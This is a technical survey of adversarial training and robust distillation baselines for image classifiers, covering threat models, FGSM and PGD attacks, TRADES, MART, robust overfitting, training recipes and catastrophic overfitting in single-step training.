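# Adversarial training and robust distillation as baselines for defences against adversarial examples

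## Adversarial examples, threat models and the purpose of a baseline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version. Typically the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. By 2004 researchers had shown that such inputs defeat the simple linear models in spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change that most increased a network's error, and found that the same change could also cause a second network trained on different data to misclassify the input.

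Researchers have since proposed many defences, and anyone who proposes another has to show that it beats what established methods already achieve. The usual baselines are networks trained with one of two such methods. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs. In adversarial distillation, a small network learns from a larger robust one while under attack.

Nearly all the evidence about them concerns image classifiers and rests on a few datasets and network designs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the reference accuracies below for networks trained in the ordinary way.

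- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them kept for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet: about 100,000 training photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.
- ImageNet: about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which most experiments crop to 224 × 224 pixels.
- ResNet-18: an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of the layers. It reaches 93.02% on CIFAR-10.
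- WideResNet: the same kind of network with more channels per layer. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width, and reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

### Threat models

To test a claim of robustness, researchers need to know which attacker it concerns. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that every defence paper include a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

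The goal is usually any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), though some attackers want one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). As for capability, the standard restriction is a limit on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write the allowed changes δ to an image x as

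$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]\}.$$

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change a picture. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers chose these limits so that the picture's true class should stay the same.

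Real attackers can ignore any such limit, for example by rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that the L∞ model is "highly limited", but defend it as an exercise because a network that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, and because the definition is precise enough to prove a defence wrong. Passing the test is necessary for real-world robustness but far from sufficient.

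The remaining part of a threat model is what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be the scores for every class (a score-based attack) or just the winning label (a decision-based attack). A transfer attack needs neither gradients nor outputs from the target. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and applies them to the target, hoping they also work there. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) draws a similar distinction.

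Defence papers normally assume a white-box attacker. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. A defence that truly withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold. For restricted attackers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a compelling threat model should at least grant knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, plus query access.

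### Why tiny changes add up

It is odd at first that a change of 3% in each colour value can overturn a confident classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a class by the sign of the total, $w^\top x$. An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

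$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. Random noise of the same size, with each sign chosen at random, typically moves the score by only about 0.017 because the contributions mostly cancel.

Whether 0.96 is enough depends on how far the image was from the boundary. To bring a score of $w^\top x$ to zero, the attacker must change every input by $|w^\top x| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) doubles this change to reverse the score exactly. In the example, a change of about 4/255 per input, half the budget, brings a score of 0.5 to zero.

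Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are linear enough for the argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this hypothesis. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are linear within each one, so if the hypothesis were correct, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random directions. The arithmetic still shows how small changes can accumulate, but it cannot fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

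### From one step to many

The linear argument leads directly to an attack. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x of true class y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to push each colour value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues pushes all of them by the full budget at once:

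$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

FGSM is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the step, so a single long step can miss nearby adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test, because many defences that stop it almost perfectly still fail against stronger attacks.

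Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with a series of short ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget: add to each colour value a random number between −ε and ε, then clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every colour value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project: pull back any colour value that is now more than ε from its original, and clip again to the range 0 to 1.
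4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard. On CIFAR-10 it used ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 in its hardest test. Practice has hardly changed since. *SDM* (2026) trains its comparison defences with 10 steps of 2/255, and *CARD* (2026) tests with 20 steps of the same size (PGD-20). Two rules of thumb also give this step size for a 10-step attack: a quarter of ε, as in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), and 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, as in *The Shape of Events* (2026). Ten such steps can move a colour value by 20/255, which is enough to cross the allowed range from any starting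 point, because that range is at most 16/255 wide.

The importance of the random start is less settled. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Cautious testers still run the attack several times and count the model as failing on an image if any run succeeds; *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses three runs. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), strong PGD attacks may need an iteration limit in the thousands to estimate robustness accurately, so PGD-20 is best read as a convention that makes results comparable across papers.

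### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier f gets right under every allowed change:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

Robustness is hard to measure because it must hold for every change in Δ, and an attack tries only some of them. If the attack finds a change that works, the image is not robust, but a working change may still exist if it finds none. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Certified methods prove lower bounds instead, but these often fall far below the true value.

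The measured robustness of a network with fixed weights depends on the attack used to test it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports a similar drop for a ResNet-18 after standard adversarial training, from 48.35% under PGD-10 to 44.33% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A new defence can therefore appear to beat its baseline merely by making the chosen attack work badly.

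Papers define attack success rate differently, and it cannot be calculated from robust accuracy alone. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every input whose prediction changes under attack, whether or not the first prediction was right. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The same CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. If the attack never corrects an error, it causes new errors on 41.5% of all test images. The success rate is then 47.5% by the second definition, as a share of the images first classified correctly. By the first definition it is between 41.5% and 54.2%, depending on how many wrong predictions change to other wrong ones. The definitions agree only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, so a success rate is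 hard to interpret without its definition.

### Ordinary knowledge distillation

The distillation baseline builds on a technique that was developed to compress models, not to defend them against attacks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted small models that needed little computation to run but were nearly as accurate as large ones. They trained a large model, the teacher, and then trained a small one, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all classes (soft labels) as well as or instead of the single true class. Soft labels carry extra information about how similar classes are. For a picture of a BMW, for example, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one much larger than it gives "carrot".

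A confident teacher gives the wrong classes probabilities so near zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by introducing a temperature T into the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A softmax with temperature T is the ordinary softmax at T = 1, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at T = 3. The teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student uses T = 1 afterwards.

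The usual measure of the mismatch between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy with the soft labels, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that the student cannot influence, so the gradients are the same. They added a smaller term for the true label. Because gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², they multiplied that part of the loss by T² to keep the balance steady when the temperature changed, and later work such as *Detecting software vulnerabilities using Language Models* (2023) does the same with the KL form.

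On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned from the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another run, the student saw no 3s during distillation, but after a correction to its bias for that class it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. These results are all for clean inputs. Lee and Chung stress that adversarial distillation also trains the student on attacked inputs.

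### What a baseline is for

If a new defence reaches 52% robust accuracy and the published figure for adversarial training is 48%, the four-point difference may come from the new idea, or from a longer or better-tuned training run, a larger network or extra training images. Pan and Yao found all of these differences mixed together on public leaderboards, so they retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks and training schedule and no outside data. A baseline serves the same purpose within a single paper by holding everything fixed except the idea under test.

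Their results also show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a defence's benefit. Standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 44.33% under AutoAttack, and 50.49% with weight averaging, a general-purpose technique that evaluates a running average of the network's weights. Repeated runs of either version varied by about 0.1 to 0.2 points. A new defence that included weight averaging could therefore score six points above the plain version even if its new idea contributed nothing. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend ablations, which remove parts of a defence to see what each one adds.

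Measuring how much clean accuracy robust models lose also requires a matched comparison. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related design. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing different architectures. Some of the matches were approximate, but the 41 exact ones give nearly the same gap, 7.9 points.

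## Training the standard baseline: PGD adversarial training and TRADES

The standard baseline is adversarial training on PGD examples with the true labels (PGD-AT). Published scores for it differ widely. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung report 40.85% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Pan and Yao report 50.49% with weight averaging. Both also used the same perturbation budget, so nearly all of the gap must come from how they trained the network.

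### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. PGD-AT makes the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum belongs to the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum belongs to the trainer, who adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. PGD serves to approximate the inner maximum. With common CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes as follows:

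1. Draw 128 training images, pad each by 4 pixels, crop it back to size at a random position, and flip some of them left to right.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD against the current network, with 10 steps of 2/255 from a random start and the true labels.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, again with the true labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and update them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

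Training uses the clean images only as starting points for the attack. The attack also has to target the network being trained. According to Mądry and colleagues, training on adversarial examples from other, similar networks does not protect against a white-box attacker, because PGD reliably finds new adversarial examples for the trained network.

Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a 10-step attack plus the weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Single-step methods avoid most of this computation, but the robustness of models trained this way to multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training set), as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA*.

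Step 2 also requires choosing whether to run the attack with the network in train or eval mode, which few papers mention. The choice matters because most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals by a mean and a variance. In train mode, the layer takes these from the current batch and also updates a stored running average. In eval mode, it uses the stored average without updating it. An attack in train mode therefore mixes statistics from ten half-finished attacks into the stored average. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the modes on six networks and recommends eval mode because it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

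### TRADES

PGD-AT trains the network only on attacked images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) started by writing the robust error, the error rate under attack, as the sum of two parts. Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error is the share it gets right when clean but that have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and, under PGD-20, a boundary error of 41.5%.

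Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. Writing $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's class probabilities, the loss for one image is

$$L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and only this term uses the true label. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The attack inside the second term maximises the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted image.

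The weight β sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and is usually 6. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the other extreme, a very large β, with a toy problem in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates between positive and negative at intervals of length ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push an input into the neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. As β grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the second. The trade-off is much less extreme for real images, but a high β still makes the classifier more stable and less accurate on clean inputs.

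Weights can't be compared across papers without checking the formulas, because papers define λ differently. Lee and Chung multiply the KL term by λ, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' notation a smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness.

### MART and misclassified examples

PGD-AT and TRADES treat every training image alike. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, because an adversarial example is by definition an altered version of an image that the model originally classified correctly. They trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network while treating one of the two sets differently.

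- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training cut robust accuracy drastically. Doing the same to the correctly classified set barely mattered.
- Attacking the misclassified images with weak FGSM instead of PGD changed little.
- Adding a KL penalty like that of TRADES to the misclassified images helped considerably, and more than adding it to the correctly classified ones.

Their method, MART, builds this into the loss:

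$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image, and δ comes from the same attack as in PGD-AT. BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class.

The last factor is the main difference from TRADES. Suppose an attack changes a network's probabilities for three classes from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. TRADES multiplies the KL divergence, about 0.21, by 6 whichever class is correct. With λ also set to 6, MART multiplies it by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 if the first class is correct, and by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 if the second is correct, in which case the network was already wrong before the attack. The three retraining experiments behind this design used one small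 network and a 20-step PGD attack, so they are weak evidence for larger networks or stronger attacks.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, with long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can get worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped just after the first cut and then fell until the end, while robust loss on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

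| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy in training | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Wider networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor current theory of deep learning fully explains this overfitting. In distillation, the choice of teacher can also cause it.

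The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from when robust accuracy was near its peak. Rice and colleagues tried several others: two penalties on large weights, blanking out a patch of each image (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup). Networks trained to the end with these methods reached at most 51.2% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Combining them with early stopping added little. Only extra training images clearly helped, raising the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

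This finding changed how researchers saw the progress since PGD-AT. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large advance. Using the same WideResNet-28-10 and 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD-AT at its best epoch and got 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains from newer algorithms. The original TRADES code had itself stopped one epoch after cutting the learning rate, so the published comparison was between an early-stopped method and one trained to the end.

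Even the corrected comparison was not quite equal, because the two methods used different values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. TRADES used 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues later trained both methods on a WideResNet-34-10 with both values, so the effect of the method can be separated from that of weight decay.

| Weight decay and batch normalisation mode | PGD-AT | TRADES |
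|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴, train | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴, eval (original TRADES) | – | 51.54% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴, train (Rice and colleagues) | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴, eval | 51.93% | 53.80% |

These are AutoAttack scores at ε = 8/255. PGD-AT leads by 0.65 points when each method uses its original settings, but TRADES leads by 1.6 to 2.2 points when the settings are equal. TRADES also has about two points lower clean accuracy (85.48% against 87.38% in the last row). The two methods did match in Rice and colleagues' experiments, but partly because PGD-AT was better tuned. TRADES itself seems to add some robustness, though much less than its first results suggested.

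### The recipe

Pang and colleagues compared the settings in 21 papers that trained robust CIFAR-10 models. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Four papers used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Only two used early stopping. Pang and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, starting from a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT that scored 48.51% under AutoAttack.

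Weight decay had the largest effect. On the WideResNet-34-10, raising it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 85.87% to 86.07%, so tuning weight decay on clean images would not reveal the problem. A network twice as wide reached only 49.03% at 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the extra width did not make up for a poor choice of weight decay. With low values, the network learned faster at first but overfit sooner. Rice and colleagues found that weight decay cannot replace early stopping, which is consistent with these results because Pang and colleagues used both.

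Rice and colleagues got the highest peak from a learning-rate schedule with sudden cuts. Every smoother schedule they tried had a lower peak and still led to overfitting. Pang and colleagues cut the rate at epochs 100 and 105 and stopped training at 110, which leaves little time for overfitting. Raising the rate gradually at the start of training made almost no difference. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered much more. SGD with momentum scored 48.51%, compared with 44.04% for the popular Adam and 42.39% for its variant AdamW.

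Choosing the checkpoint on the test set would leak information about the test images into the result. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and keeping the checkpoint that was most robust on them. On a close relative of ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that was most robust on the test set. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, so researchers have no good reason to skip the held-out set.

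Label smoothing takes part of the target probability from the true class and spreads it over all classes, which discourages overconfidence. In Pang and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-18, a smoothing factor of 0.3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.24%, while 0.4 lowered it to 48.83%. They suggest a factor of 0.1 to 0.2 and warn that smoothing can mask gradients, so anyone who uses it needs to test with more than a short PGD attack.

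A short attack can miss other problems too. Some methods weaken the training attack in early epochs to preserve clean accuracy. When Pang and colleagues tried one of these, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56% and accuracy under PGD-10 fell only from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

Weight averaging came into common use later and has a large effect. After each update of the weights θ, the program moves the running average $\bar\theta$ slightly towards them:

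$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

Pan and Yao set τ to 0.9995, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) = 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. Averaging added about 1% to the training time of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, averaged | Clean, plain | Clean, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% | 85.35% | 82.36% |
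| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% | 59.11% | 57.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% | 51.37% | 48.07% |

When Lee and Chung added averaging to six existing distillation methods, AutoAttack accuracy rose by a similar amount, 2.9 to 6.0 points.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Zhao and colleagues list among the options for training, perturbs the model's weights much as an attack perturbs its inputs. Before each update, the trainer shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then undoes the shift. This favours weights that still work well after small changes, but it adds computation to every step.

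### How far the recipe moves the baseline

The table shows five published results for PGD-AT on a ResNet-18, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and without outside data.

| Source | Checkpoint | Averaging | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung | no rule stated | no | 84.27% | 40.85% |
| Pan and Yao | best PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images | no | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| Pang and colleagues | best PGD-10 | no | 82.52% | 48.51% |
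| Pang and colleagues, label smoothing 0.3 | best PGD-10 | no | 82.51% | 49.24% |
| Pan and Yao | best PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images | yes | 82.36% | 50.49% |

The scores differ by up to 9.6 points, although all three groups used SGD with momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 128. Readers therefore can't tell a strong baseline from a weak one from these four settings alone.

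Lee and Chung's score probably comes from the last epoch. They trained for 200 epochs with learning-rate cuts at 100 and 150, the same schedule on which Rice and colleagues first saw robust overfitting. They note that their distilled students typically peak around epochs 100 to 110. They also credit their method's advantage to reduced overfitting, which they measure as the drop from the best epoch to the last, and that explanation makes most sense if they compared final networks. Their method also uses weight averaging, and they tested the rival distillation methods with averaging but not PGD-AT or TRADES.

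Lee and Chung report 46.46% for TRADES, 5.6 points above their PGD-AT result. Pang and colleagues found a lead of about two points in matched runs on a larger network. Testing at the last epoch may have widened Lee and Chung's gap, but the two methods ended within a point of each other in Rice and colleagues' runs, so the cause remains unclear. Treating 5.6 points as the usual benefit of TRADES would be unwise.

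Pan and Yao report results for PGD-AT both with and without weight averaging, although they state that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing with a factor of 0.4 to every method. They don't explain the discrepancy, but plain PGD-AT was probably an exception. Their memory figures support this: on CIFAR-10, plain PGD-AT needed 1.30 GB, while the averaged version and all the other methods needed at least 1.39 GB. One would expect this difference if only the plain version kept no second copy of the weights. We can't tell whether it was also trained without label smoothing. The averaged version is therefore the proper baseline for the other methods in their benchmark.

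The benefit of averaging also depends on the baseline. Pan and Yao's plain PGD-AT scores 4.2 points below that of Pang and colleagues, even though both picked a checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy. One plausible cause is the learning rate, which Pan and Yao changed smoothly over 100 epochs. The averaged score is only 2.0 points above Pang and colleagues' 48.51%, and 1.3 points above their version with label smoothing. Averaging may therefore partly compensate for a schedule that suits plain PGD-AT badly. None of these three papers tested averaging with the schedule that cuts the learning rate suddenly, so how much it adds to a well-tuned PGD-AT is uncertain.

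### Settings to report

A reader can judge a baseline if its authors report the following:

- The network, the training images and any outside data.
- The training attack: ε, number of steps, step size, starting point and batch normalisation mode. Some TRADES experiments use ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, and the two are not quite the same test.
- The loss, with its formula and the value of any trade-off weight.
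- The optimiser, batch size, weight decay, number of epochs and full learning-rate schedule.
- Label smoothing, weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, with their values, and whether the baseline and the new defence both use them.
- The rule for choosing the checkpoint and the images it relied on, with the score at the last epoch beside the score at the chosen one. A large difference between them reveals robust overfitting.
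- Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over several runs. PGD alone is not enough, particularly for TRADES, whose robustness researchers can overestimate, as *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) warns.

Published results also give a rough check on a baseline's robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, without outside data, PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 can reach about 48.5% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.5% with it. On a WideResNet-34-10 without averaging, PGD-AT can reach about 52% and TRADES about 54%. If a baseline falls several points short of these figures, researchers should find out why before claiming an improvement over it.

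## Matching training cost, model size and data

Even a well-trained baseline gives a misleading comparison if the new defence uses a larger network, more training images or more computation. In an extreme case, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench uses the TRADES loss from 2019 with ordinary settings and reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, about 20 points more than a good TRADES baseline on a WideResNet-34-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) got this result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by using a bigger network, 300 million generated images and far more computation.

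### Single-step training

Most of the compute in PGD-AT goes to its 10-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the attack makes a training step take nine times as much compute, slightly less than the number of passes suggests, probably because the attack steps need no gradients for the weights. Single-step training replaces PGD with a one-step attack, usually FGSM, so each update needs only two passes. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 1,996 seconds for 100 epochs of FGSM training and 7,027 seconds for PGD-AT with weight averaging.

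Free-AT saves computation in a different way, by computing the gradients for both the image and the weights in one backward pass. It repeats each batch several times and updates both the attack and the network on every pass.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. The model's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while it continued to resist FGSM. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

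Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to see what changed. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The single step no longer pointed towards inputs that would fool the network, which was in effect training on harmless images.

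Teymourian and colleagues link the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust only at the points where that step lands, and not in the rest of the allowed range. They call this epsilon overfitting. One of their collapsed networks did badly against FGSM steps of 2/255 but well against steps of 6/255, although an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use either.

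The training loss is a poor indicator of a collapse in robustness. Pan moved in small steps from the running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Weak tests are also poor indicators, since accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse.

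### Ways to prevent the collapse

Most remedies make the single-step attack more varied or keep the loss closer to linear around each image.

- **Random starts.** FGSM-RS adds random noise within the budget before taking the gradient step.
- **Stronger noise.** N-FGSM draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result back to the budget. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits these two changes with preventing the collapse.
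- **Gradient alignment.** GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. This keeps a single step informative, but computing the penalty is expensive.
- **Informed starts.** FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations found earlier in training. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation, meaning one change that works on many images.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the step size during training. It compares the image gradient before the attack step with the one after it, and training computes nearly all of this anyway. If the loss is linear, the two agree and their agreement score v is 1. The largest step for the next batch is

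$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right).$$

An average score of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04, or about 10/255, and scores above roughly 0.68 give the maximum of 16/255. SORA then draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each colour value, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed distance.

N-FGSM and SORA can both train on perturbations larger than ε. The threat model allows this because ε limits only the attacker. Still, a PGD-AT baseline trained with a slightly larger ε would help test whether the larger perturbations alone explain a gain.

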